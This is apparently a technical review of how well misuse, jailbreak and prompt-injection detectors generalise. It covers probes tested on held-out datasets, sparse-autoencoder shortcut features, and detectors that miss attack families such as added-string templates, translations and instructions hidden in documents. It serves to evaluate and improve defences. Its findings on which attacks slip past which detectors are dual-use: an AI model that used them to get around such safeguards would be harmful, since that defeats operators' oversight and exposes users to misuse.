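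## Holding out whole datasets from an 18-dataset prompt-attack benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes using 18 datasets, which should reduce the effect of any single dataset's quirks. The probes still did much worse on a dataset they had not seen than in cross-validation.

The collection has about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. The benign prompts are mostly ordinary instructions, plus 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin merged two datasets of password attacks, which left 17 datasets for most tests. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and six contain both.

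### Cross-validation compared with leave-one-dataset-out

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, Fomin shuffles all the prompts together, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. For leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, he trains 17 probes, each on 16 of the datasets, and uses each to score every prompt in the held-out dataset. He then computes the accuracy on each dataset and a single AUC from all 105,000 scores.

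| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap reported, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) Six of the datasets come with official test sets, on which the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997. These test prompts were separate from the training prompts but came from the same sources, so testing on them did not reveal the probe's weaker performance on held-out datasets.

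If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the drop from 0.996 to 0.912 halves d′ from about 3.8 to 1.9 and lowers the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 92% to 34%. Fomin's measurements roughly agree. At a threshold that flagged 0.4% of the prompts in the purely benign datasets, the held-out detection rate was 12% to 46%, depending on the type of attack. At a threshold that flagged 3%, it was 54% to 88%.

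### What the source alone gives away

If a dataset contains only malicious prompts, a probe that recognises the dataset can classify its prompts correctly without recognising the attack. Based on the sizes and labels of Fomin's datasets, a classifier that knew only which dataset each prompt came from, and used that dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score, would classify 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUC of about 0.97.

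The AUC is so high because it mostly compares malicious and benign prompts from different datasets, such as a password attack and a trivia question. Only about 2% of the malicious-benign pairs come from the same dataset.

A classifier can also easily tell which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained one on features of Llama's activations, and it named the right dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% using raw activations. Always naming the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time.

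This does not prove that the misuse probes use the source. The datasets differ in subject as well as style, so a classifier can often identify the source by recognising the kind of attack, which is legitimate for a misuse detector.

The source of a prompt cannot explain the whole gap either. Half the prompts in the jayavibhav dataset are malicious, so knowing that a prompt came from it does not help predict the label. Yet the probe classified 94.5% of the dataset's official test prompts correctly when it had trained on the dataset, and 69.1% when it had not. Training on jayavibhav must have taught the probe how attacks differ from benign prompts within that dataset, and it did not learn much of this from the other datasets. Across five of the six mixed datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points. Fomin concludes that purely malicious and purely benign datasets do not drive the gap,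 but it is safer to conclude that they are not its only cause. Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold, so the 12.5-point gap cannot be compared with the 8.4-point gap in AUC.

The AUC of 0.996 is probably accurate for new prompts from the same 17 datasets in the same proportions, but it overestimates performance on a chatbot whose malicious and benign requests arrive through the same channel and look alike. The drop to 0.912 reflects a separate failure, the probe's poor transfer to new datasets.

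### Uneven results across datasets

The table shows Llama probes on the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap (password attacks) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
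| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The official deepset test has only 116 prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

Datasets with the same kind of attack can give very different results. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the held-out probes detected 90.8% of the first and 42.8% of the second. Among datasets of hidden instructions, accuracy was 98.9% on InjecAgent and 63.1% on BIPIA.

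The held-out results also depend on the language model, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, while probes on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of it. Probes on the larger Llama-3.3-70B detected 29% or 65%, depending on the layer.

Holding out a dataset can also make the remaining data misleading. Without the Enron emails, many of the emails left in training contain attacks, so a probe may learn that email formatting is suspicious. This could be why the probe flagged 17% of the Enron emails but only 0.4% of Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. A dataset in a format absent from training might have caused fewer false alarms.

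All these accuracies use a threshold of 0.5, although the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. On some datasets, the classifier also did poorly at ranking attacks above benign prompts. The AUC within BIPIA was only 0.655, compared with 0.994 within safeguard. Setting the best threshold for each dataset would require labels from that dataset, which an operator facing new attacks does not have. *Gate AI* (2026), which tests a commercial-style detector on 16 public benchmarks, instead uses one threshold for all of them, chosen to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

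A probe can lose this much accuracy and still be useful. At a 3% false-alarm rate, Fomin's probes caught 60% of hidden instructions in datasets held out of training, while Meta's detector LlamaGuard caught 27%. LlamaGuard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97% to the probes' 64%. Such comparisons can favour a released detector if its developers trained it on the same benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) checks one released detector for this by measuring the overlap between its published training data and the benchmark cited in its favour.

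### Sparse autoencoders and the retention score

To find out what the probes rely on, Fomin needed features that people can interpret, but a single number in a model's activations usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original activations. The one for Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at any token.

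Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, and they guess which concept by reading the texts that activate it most. One feature in Fomin's probe seems to respond to toxic role play and another to chemicals and explosives. These guesses can be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

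A linear probe on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin's retention score measures how much of the weight survives when a dataset is missing:

retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without that dataset / weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all datasets included. Its weight falls to 0.3 when Fomin leaves out mosscap, but stays between 1.8 and 2.1 when any other dataset is left out. Its retention is 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less.

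A low score means that a feature depends on one dataset, but the feature may still detect a real kind of attack. InjecAgent, for example, is the only dataset in which attacks arrive in a tool's output, so a feature that correctly recognised such attacks might lose its weight without InjecAgent and count as a shortcut. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks and accounts for 6 of the 14 shortcuts among the features Fomin examined most closely. Some of those 6 may be genuine signs of a password attack. The score can also miss shortcuts, because a feature that detects a style shared by two datasets may keep its weight when only one of them is removed.

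### Does class separation pick out the stable features?

Fomin took the 50 features with the largest weights and compared their retention with their firing ratio, a simple measure of separation. The firing ratio is how often a feature is active on malicious prompts divided by how often it is active on benign ones.

| | Ratio below 1.5 | Ratio of 1.5 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | 6 | 14 |
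| Stable | 13 | 23 | 36 |
| Total | 21 | 29 | 50 |
| Share that are shortcuts | 38% | 21% | 28% |

A developer who kept only the features with a high ratio would keep 29, of which six are shortcuts. Choosing features by separation therefore lowers the share of shortcuts from 28% to 21%, but a feature with a high ratio can still be a shortcut. One of the six keeps only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset is held out.

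A shortcut can have a high ratio. Mosscap supplies 21% of all malicious prompts. A feature that is active on every mosscap prompt and on nothing else would have an infinite ratio, because it would never be active on a benign prompt, but it would be useless for detecting any other attack.

This table gives fairly weak evidence that separation helps at all. If ratio and retention were unrelated, a difference this large would still appear about one time in five. The ratio also measures separation in only one direction. Three of the eight shortcuts in the left column are active more often on benign prompts than on malicious ones, so they may separate the classes well in the other direction.

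A better measure, the separation d_a of each feature, gives clearer support. Fomin calculated it under the name Cohen's d, and it averaged 0.48 for stable features and 0.31 for shortcuts. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

The share of features that count as shortcuts depends heavily on the retention threshold. Of the 50 features, 14% are shortcuts at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. On Gemma-3-27B, the share is 44% at the usual threshold of 0.5.

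### Removing shortcuts and trying seven remedies

If the shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should improve the held-out results. Fomin removed all 14, and the average AUC within the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. He thinks the classifier relies instead on other features that carry much the same information. He doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

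He also tried seven standard remedies for classifiers that depend too much on the source of their data. The table shows how much each remedy changed the overall held-out score.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Training a network so that a second classifier cannot tell the source from its features | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
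| Giving each prompt a weight of 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Giving each prompt a weight of 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, found the 16 directions it used most, and deleted them from the activations before training the misuse probe. This raised accuracy by 21 points on LLMail, a dataset of email attacks, but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the source seem to also carry information about the attack, so deleting them can remove information the probe needs.

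These results do not show that the gap is permanent. Balancing malicious and benign prompts was hardly a new test, because the probes already did so by default, and Fomin says he did not tune the other remedies exhaustively. All seven also work with the same prompts, and none adds matched benign examples, which reduced false alarms in Kale and Vishwanath's experiments.

### How far to trust the held-out AUC

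The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, which may use different scales. For example, one probe might score the benign prompts in its held-out dataset 0.1 and the malicious ones 0.3, while another scores them 0.4 and 0.9. Each probe has an AUC of 1 on its own dataset. In the pooled scores, the malicious prompts at 0.3 rank below the benign ones at 0.4, so the AUC falls to 0.75 if the four groups of prompts are the same size.

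In small biological studies, this effect can be large. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) reports pooled AUCs below 0.3 in ten-fold cross-validation on random data, where the correct value is 0.5. This happens because holding out a positive example slightly reduces the share of positives in the training data, so the classifier gives that example a slightly lower score. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) reports an average AUC of 0.23 for logistic regression on random data with one example held out at a time.

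The imbalance usually shrinks as the held-out part grows, unless that part contains only one class. Leaving out LLMail lowers the share of malicious prompts in Fomin's training data from 47% to 41%, and leaving out Dolly raises it to 52%. Fomin weights the two classes equally when training the probes, which should remove most of this effect. But equal weighting doesn't otherwise put the probes' scores on a common scale, and about 98% of the comparisons behind the pooled AUC are between scores from two different probes.

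Part of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from the pooling. The pooling affects cross-validation less, because the five cross-validation probes train on nearly identical mixtures. But pooling cannot explain the drops in accuracy on single datasets, since each of those figures comes from one probe.

Parker and colleagues recommend calculating the AUC separately for each held-out part and averaging the results. But AUC can't be calculated for the 11 datasets that contain only one class. Fomin could instead have excluded one varied benign set from all training, then used each probe to score both that set and the dataset held out from that probe's training.

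The choice of layer may push the score the other way. Fomin says he picked the layer and token for each model by held-out accuracy, so the test data influenced the choice of probe. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this oracle selection and warns that it can make results too optimistic. The effect is probably small for Llama, since Fomin reports layer 31, with a weighted accuracy of 81.8%, although layer 27 reached 82.3%. Using one layer and token for all 17 datasets also leaves little room for luck, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends several test sets for this reason. If he had picked the best of his seven combinations of layer and token separately for each dataset, the average accuracy over datasets would have risen from 80.6% to 85.8%. Nested cross-validation, with whole datasets as the folds,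 would avoid the problem.

Holding out a single dataset can make the test too easy if related datasets stay in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench or HarmBench alone, the other stayed in training. When he held out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out the whole category changed accuracy by only about one point. Accuracy on one dataset, LLMail, rose by 9.9 points when the other hidden-instruction datasets were also held out.

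Copies cause a similar problem. About 10.5% of the prompts, all benign, have an exact copy in another dataset. When only one of the two datasets is held out, the copies in the other stay in the training data, so leave-one-dataset-out doesn't eliminate this leak, although Fomin writes that it does. The accuracy on benign datasets may therefore be slightly too high.

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, accounts only for the choice of prompts. The choice of datasets adds far more uncertainty. If the 17 datasets were a random sample of all the datasets a detector might be used on, the average accuracy of 80.6% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. They are not a random sample, and none of them includes attacks adapted to the probe, a limitation that Fomin acknowledges.

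### Features ranked by class difference in two earlier studies

Two studies from 2025 chose sparse-autoencoder features directly by how well they separated the classes, then tested them on changed data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to misuse. They kept the features whose average values differed most between the classes in the training data, usually 16 or 128 features, and trained a probe on those. They avoided feature selection bias by choosing features on the training data alone.

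Even so, when the test data resembled the training data, these probes beat ordinary methods on only 2.2% of tasks. The researchers also altered the test data for eight tasks, for instance by translating it, and on those tasks the probes often did worse than a probe on the raw activations.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on French translations. It responded strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so it failed to transfer even though it tracked the phrase itself rather than an accident of the dataset.

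Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts caused the failure. For each of three tasks, they took the eight features that best separated the classes, had one language model describe them, and had another rank them by relevance. Dropping the less relevant features raised the AUC on altered data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. The paper's statements about the third task conflict. These gains were much smaller than the losses from altering the data, so most of the failure came from relevant features that did not generalise.

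In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how well sparse autoencoder features detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on HarmBench and Alpaca, with some jailbreaks added, and tested them on other datasets with two new jailbreaks. They chose features either by the difference between class averages in the training data or by a regression that sets most weights to zero, with similar results. A single feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features were near-perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new data, where a probe on all the raw activations had an AUC of 0.999.

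Fomin also found that raw activations did better than sparse-autoencoder features on Llama, with a held-out AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.838. But on Gemma-3-27B, sparse-autoencoder features did better, with an accuracy of 76.2% compared with 68.3% for raw activations.

The 0.999 seems hard to reconcile with Fomin's much lower figures, but Smith and colleagues included jailbreaks and harmless prompts with alarming content in their training data, and removed formatting differences between the datasets. Their test was also narrower. One of the new datasets was AdvBench, and Fomin's results suggest that training on HarmBench prepares a classifier well for it.

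Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a discussion of the study that it provides little evidence about sparse autoencoders. He argued that even perfect features might not generalise better if a probe simply picks a few of them. He would consider it a fairer test if people used their understanding of the features to choose which to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to this by dropping irrelevant features, but they tried it on only three tasks and had a language model judge which features were irrelevant.

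Ranking features by class difference helped Smith and colleagues find faults in their data. One of the features that best separated Alpaca from HarmBench appeared to respond to question marks. They checked the prompts and found that Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and machine-written text, where a feature that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They could also find this fault without a sparse autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and checking which tokens scored highest.

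## Twelve jailbreak families tested at a fixed false-alarm rate

Fomin's held-out AUC of 0.912 sums up performance over all thresholds, including some that would flag half of all legitimate requests. An operator has to pick one threshold, usually by deciding what share of legitimate requests the detector may flag, which is called the false-alarm budget. In *Beyond AUROC*, Mohammad Tehabsim, Basil Al-Housani and colleagues at the University at Albany set budgets of 5% and 1% and measured how many prompts from each of twelve jailbreak families the detectors caught. Some detectors with an AUC above 0.9 for a family missed almost every prompt in it.

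### Four internal detectors and a baseline

Four of the detectors use signals from inside a language model, and the fifth uses only the text of the prompt:

- MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) compares a prompt's activations at every layer with those of 1,600 stored prompts.
- GradSafe works out how training on the prompt would change the model's weights, and compares this with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts.
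- HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations match a pattern associated with refusals.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on MTK's 1,600 stored prompts.
- Windowed perplexity, the baseline, measures how improbable a language model finds passages of the prompt.

MTK comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They expected benign prompts to stay close to other benign prompts in every layer, and jailbreaks to look malicious in some layers and benign in others. The detector works as follows:

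1. Store the activations of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts at each layer. These are the reference data.
2. For a new prompt, rank all 1,600 stored prompts at each layer by their distance from it.
3. Average the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. If they are also the ten nearest overall, the average is 5.5. If three malicious prompts are closer than any benign one, it is 8.5.
4. Collect the averages from all layers and score how unusual the list is, using an isolation forest. This method makes random splits in the data and measures how quickly they separate one example from the rest. It learns what is usual from benign prompts only.

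Zhang and colleagues reported a mean AUC of 0.940 over ten attacks on Llama-2. For one attack, they reported a detection rate of 95% at a 5% false-alarm rate, with the threshold set on 200 curated benign prompts.

The twelve families come from the public release of MTK. They include prompts with an added string of characters, translations into a less common language, requests split into parts, persuasive rewordings, prompts refined by another language model, and jailbreaks collected from real users.

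### Setting the threshold from benign prompts

Setting a threshold requires no attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues scored a set of benign calibration prompts and set the threshold so that the share scoring above it matched the false-alarm budget. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, ten prompts score above the threshold. The false-alarm rate on new prompts from the same source should be near 5%, although with so few calibration prompts, chance could push it to about 9%.

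They calibrated on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then measured false alarms on benign prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed into a chatbot. MTK flagged 11.6% of these prompts on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. An operator who receives 100,000 legitimate prompts a day would expect 5,000 false alarms but could get more than 27,000.

They then recalibrated on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the results on Llama-2, with detection rates averaged over the twelve families.

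| Detector | False alarms on real prompts, 5% curated threshold | Detection, 5% curated threshold | Detection, 5% real-prompt threshold | Detection, 1% real-prompt threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

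Recalibration changes the threshold but not the probe's ranking of prompts. The probe caught 95.4% of the attacks, but only at a threshold that also flagged a fifth of real users' harmless prompts.

The curated threshold was too low because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real prompts. MTK and the probe also have Dolly prompts in their reference data, which probably lowers their scores for new Dolly prompts further. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and perplexity don't have it and still exceeded the false-alarm budget on all four language models.

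The small calibration set didn't cause the excess false alarms either. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than with the Dolly threshold. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the Dolly thresholds exceeded the false-alarm budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. Some of the flagged WildChat prompts may really be malicious, because an automatic method labelled them, but removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

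A curated threshold can also be too strict. HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts on Mistral, and recalibration raised its mean detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

Zhang and colleagues had already used ToxicChat prompts in their main comparison, and their AUC of 0.940 for MTK on Llama-2 is close to the 0.935 that Tehabsim and colleagues found, so these results don't mean that the published AUC was inflated. The 95% detection rate, however, doesn't carry over to real users, because its threshold was set on curated prompts.

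### Why a high AUC can go with a low detection rate

The table gives MTK's AUC and its detection rate for five of the families, at the 5% budget set on real prompts.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template with an added string | 0.942; 11.4% | 0.918; 0.2% | 0.981; 100% | 0.850; 2.6% |
| Translation | 0.902; 3.4% | 0.975; 75.2% | 0.958; 68.8% | 0.866; 10.8% |
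| Templates evolved by a search program | 0.969; 93.6% | 0.984; 95.6% | 0.925; 10.8% | 0.961; 74.4% |
| Request split into parts | 0.922; 58.4% | 0.960; 86.2% | 0.928; 12.4% | 0.957; 78.8% |
| Collected from real users | 0.981; 96.3% | 0.982; 93.8% | 0.985; 93.8% | 0.936; 72.5% |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.935; 57.0% | 0.962; 74.2% | 0.943; 60.8% | 0.912; 55.4% |

Take the template family on Llama-2, with an AUC of 0.942. If attack and benign scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the separation would be

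d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.942) = 1.414 × 1.572 ≈ 2.22

and the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate would be

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + 2.22) = Φ(−1.645 + 2.22) = Φ(0.58) ≈ 0.72

MTK caught 11.4%, not 72%. An AUC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of benign prompts score higher than an attack from this family. If the attacks all have nearly the same score, about 5.8% of benign prompts outscore each of them. A threshold that only 5% of benign prompts exceed would then be just above all the attacks, and MTK would miss them.

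The family's scores are close together. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, a difference of 11 false alarms in the test set of 500 benign prompts. A slightly different calibration sample could therefore have made the Llama-2 result much better or worse. The miss on Llama-3 depends less on the sample, because on average 8.2% of benign prompts there score higher than an attack.

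All 500 prompts in this family contain the same harmful request, so the result might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 prompts with different requests and got nearly the same detection rates: 11.2% on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna.

The problem also occurs with detectors other than MTK and in other families. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. Without the template family, the count falls to nine, and in eight of those the translation family meets the same criteria.

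In other cases the ranking itself was poor. For the template family on Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUC of 0.09 and the probe had 0.59, so lowering the threshold would not help either detector much.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe on Llama-3 had the highest mean detection rate of any internal detector, 41.6%. MTK detected 17.4% on the same model, although its mean AUC was higher (0.962, against 0.938 for the probe). At a 5% false-alarm rate, MTK detected 74.2% and the probe 68.3%. A developer who chose between them by AUC would therefore get the worse detector at the 1% rate.

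Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also found that no detector was best in every test setting. Neural text classifiers did best overall, but a simple word-based classifier was competitive with them on a benchmark with hard negatives.

A detector with a poor average can still be useful for one family. The perplexity baseline had a mean AUC of 0.52 to 0.60, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught every attack in the template family on three of the four language models, because the added string makes the text improbable. An operator could run it alongside an internal detector, but each would need a stricter threshold than it would alone to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%.

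### Random seeds and reference data

The MTK release specifies one random seed for each language model. The seed determines which prompts go into the reference data, which attacks the test uses and how the isolation forest splits the data. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with seeds 0 to 49 and found that the released seed ranked second of about 50 by mean AUC on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. They draw no conclusion about why the release uses these seeds.

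A top-ranked run overstates typical performance, as does the best of many classifiers in Boulesteix and Strobl's experiment. The mean AUC varied little between seeds, so the effect on it is probably small, but detection rates for single families varied far more. On Mistral, MTK detected every prompt in the template family with the released seed, but across the 50 seeds its detection rate for that family ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30%. With every seed, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had a detection rate below 20%.

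When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference data, keeping the test prompts and the forest fixed, the range on Mistral was still 0% to 100%. They caution that the variation between draws was not consistently larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the reference data, using nine combinations of benign and malicious sources. The mean AUC was 0.880, with a standard deviation of 0.034, and they considered MTK robust. But they reported only the AUC, which would not show a family moving from just above the threshold to just below it.

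To test cause and effect, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the template family. In the control version, the replacements were ordinary malicious prompts. They recalibrated the threshold to the 5% false-alarm rate each time and averaged the results over three draws of the reference data.

| Language model | Template family, ordinary replacements | Template family, similar replacements | Other eleven families, ordinary replacements | Other eleven families, similar replacements |
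|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

Adding the similar prompts greatly increased detection of the template family on three models, but on two of those, detection of the other families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral, detection of the template family fell slightly, and MTK lost most of its detection of the others. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore has to retest every other family. The added examples also mean that the family is no longer new to the detector, so the 100% detection rate on Llama-3 and Vicuna doesn't measure how well it detects attacks that nobody has collected yet.

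MTK's scoring explains part of this sensitivity. The isolation forest flags unusual patterns of neighbours, whether or not those patterns are malicious. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, prompts from the template family had fewer malicious neighbours than benign prompts, the opposite of what MTK's designers expected from a jailbreak. On Llama-2, the family's AUC also depended on a few badly formatted entries in the reference data. The released version contains three among its 1,600 prompts, and replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUC.

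### Published attacks and older models

Tehabsim and colleagues used only published attacks, and their attacker knows nothing about the detector. An attacker who adapts to it would presumably do better. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who optimises prompts against MTK with full knowledge of how it works, and reported detection rates of 76% on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna. But they set the threshold on curated prompts, and a threshold of this kind flagged about a quarter of real users' prompts on both models. The detection rates would probably be lower at a 5% false-alarm rate on real users' prompts.

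The four language models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems. GradSafe's developers released a version for Llama-2 only, and Tehabsim and colleagues adapted it to the other models. They also adapted HiddenDetect, and they warn against reading their results as a ranking of detectors.

The detection rate is the share of attack prompts caught, not the amount of harm prevented. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harmful information someone could act on. Some of the missed jailbreaks may therefore have produced nothing usable.

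### Detectors that give attacks a score near zero

Recalibration can fix a badly placed threshold, but not overlapping scores. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) compared these two problems in released prompt-injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in a dataset of direct injections, then left it unchanged for other kinds of input. One kind was ordinary emails and tables with a hidden "hijack" instruction, which makes the model answer in a different form, such as another language, but is harmless in itself.

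The last column of the table shows the share of hijack instructions missed after Biswas reset the threshold to flag 1% of the ordinary documents.

| Detector | Direct injections missed | Jailbreaks missed | Hijack instructions missed | False alarms on ordinary documents | Hijack instructions missed, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 55% | 14% | 69% | 40% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53% | 1% | 69% | 15% | 96% |
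| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 84% | 8% | 97% | 3% | 100% |

The new threshold keeps false alarms low, but the detectors then catch almost no attacks. The AUC for hijack instructions was between 0.42 and 0.63, so no threshold would have worked well. The detectors seem to respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction in a document. ProtectAI's detector gave harmless-sounding hijack instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document.

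Biswas is most concerned about how low the detectors score the attacks they miss. The study measures this as severity, the average of 1 minus the score over all missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack with enough misses to measure, even though the miss rate ranged widely. It varied so little largely because of how it is defined. An attack counts as missed only if it scores below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity could not have been lower than 0.97. The missed attacks still scored well below the thresholds, at about 0.001 to 0.007 on average. An operator who reads such a score as the probability of an attack will be badly misled.

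Evaluators usually check such probabilities by computing the calibration error. They group inputs by score, compare each group's average score with its share of attacks, and average the gaps. For harmful instructions hidden in documents, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of only 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The difference comes mostly from the mix of inputs, because only 60 of the 838 were attacks, and 60/838 × 0.907 is about 0.065.

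Biswas is right that a low overall error can hide missed attacks, but the error on attacks alone doesn't really measure calibration. A detector that gave all 838 inputs a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated but useless, and its error on attacks alone would be 0.93. The detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate also reveals missed attacks and is easier to interpret.

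Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two small language models with no other defence, and a little over 40% of the instructions worked. For ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard, missed instructions worked about as often as caught ones, so the attacks these detectors missed were not just the weak ones.

As a remedy, Biswas proposes training detectors to recognise a planted instruction whatever its content and to penalise confident misses. The study tests neither idea. Biswas also argues against relying on human review of uncertain cases, because a missed attack with a score near zero would not be flagged as uncertain.

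Biswas also asked a general language model to judge each input. Its AUC for hijack instructions was 0.909, yet it missed 80.5% of them at the fixed threshold, which flagged only 0.1% of the ordinary documents. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold, but a better threshold might still miss most of these attacks. If the scores for attacks and for ordinary documents were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.909 would mean detecting only about 33% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

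Some evidence suggests that different training data help. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Zhuowen Liu compared fifteen released detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate. Horizon-Labs, trained on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, caught 82% and 100% of the attacks in two simulated environments for AI agents. Liu found none of those attacks in the training data that could be checked. Horizon-Labs caught only 38% of the attacks in BIPIA, the source of the hidden instructions in Biswas's study. PIGuard, whose training data include BIPIA documents, caught 95% of the BIPIA attacks and 2% of those in one of the agent environments.

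These detection rates are for published attacks that do not adapt, and Liu set each threshold on the same benign inputs used for the test, which favours the detectors. Detectors that flagged many harmless tool outputs in one agent environment tended to do so in the other, but their ranking by detection rate changed considerably.

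## Detectors that still catch attack families held out of training

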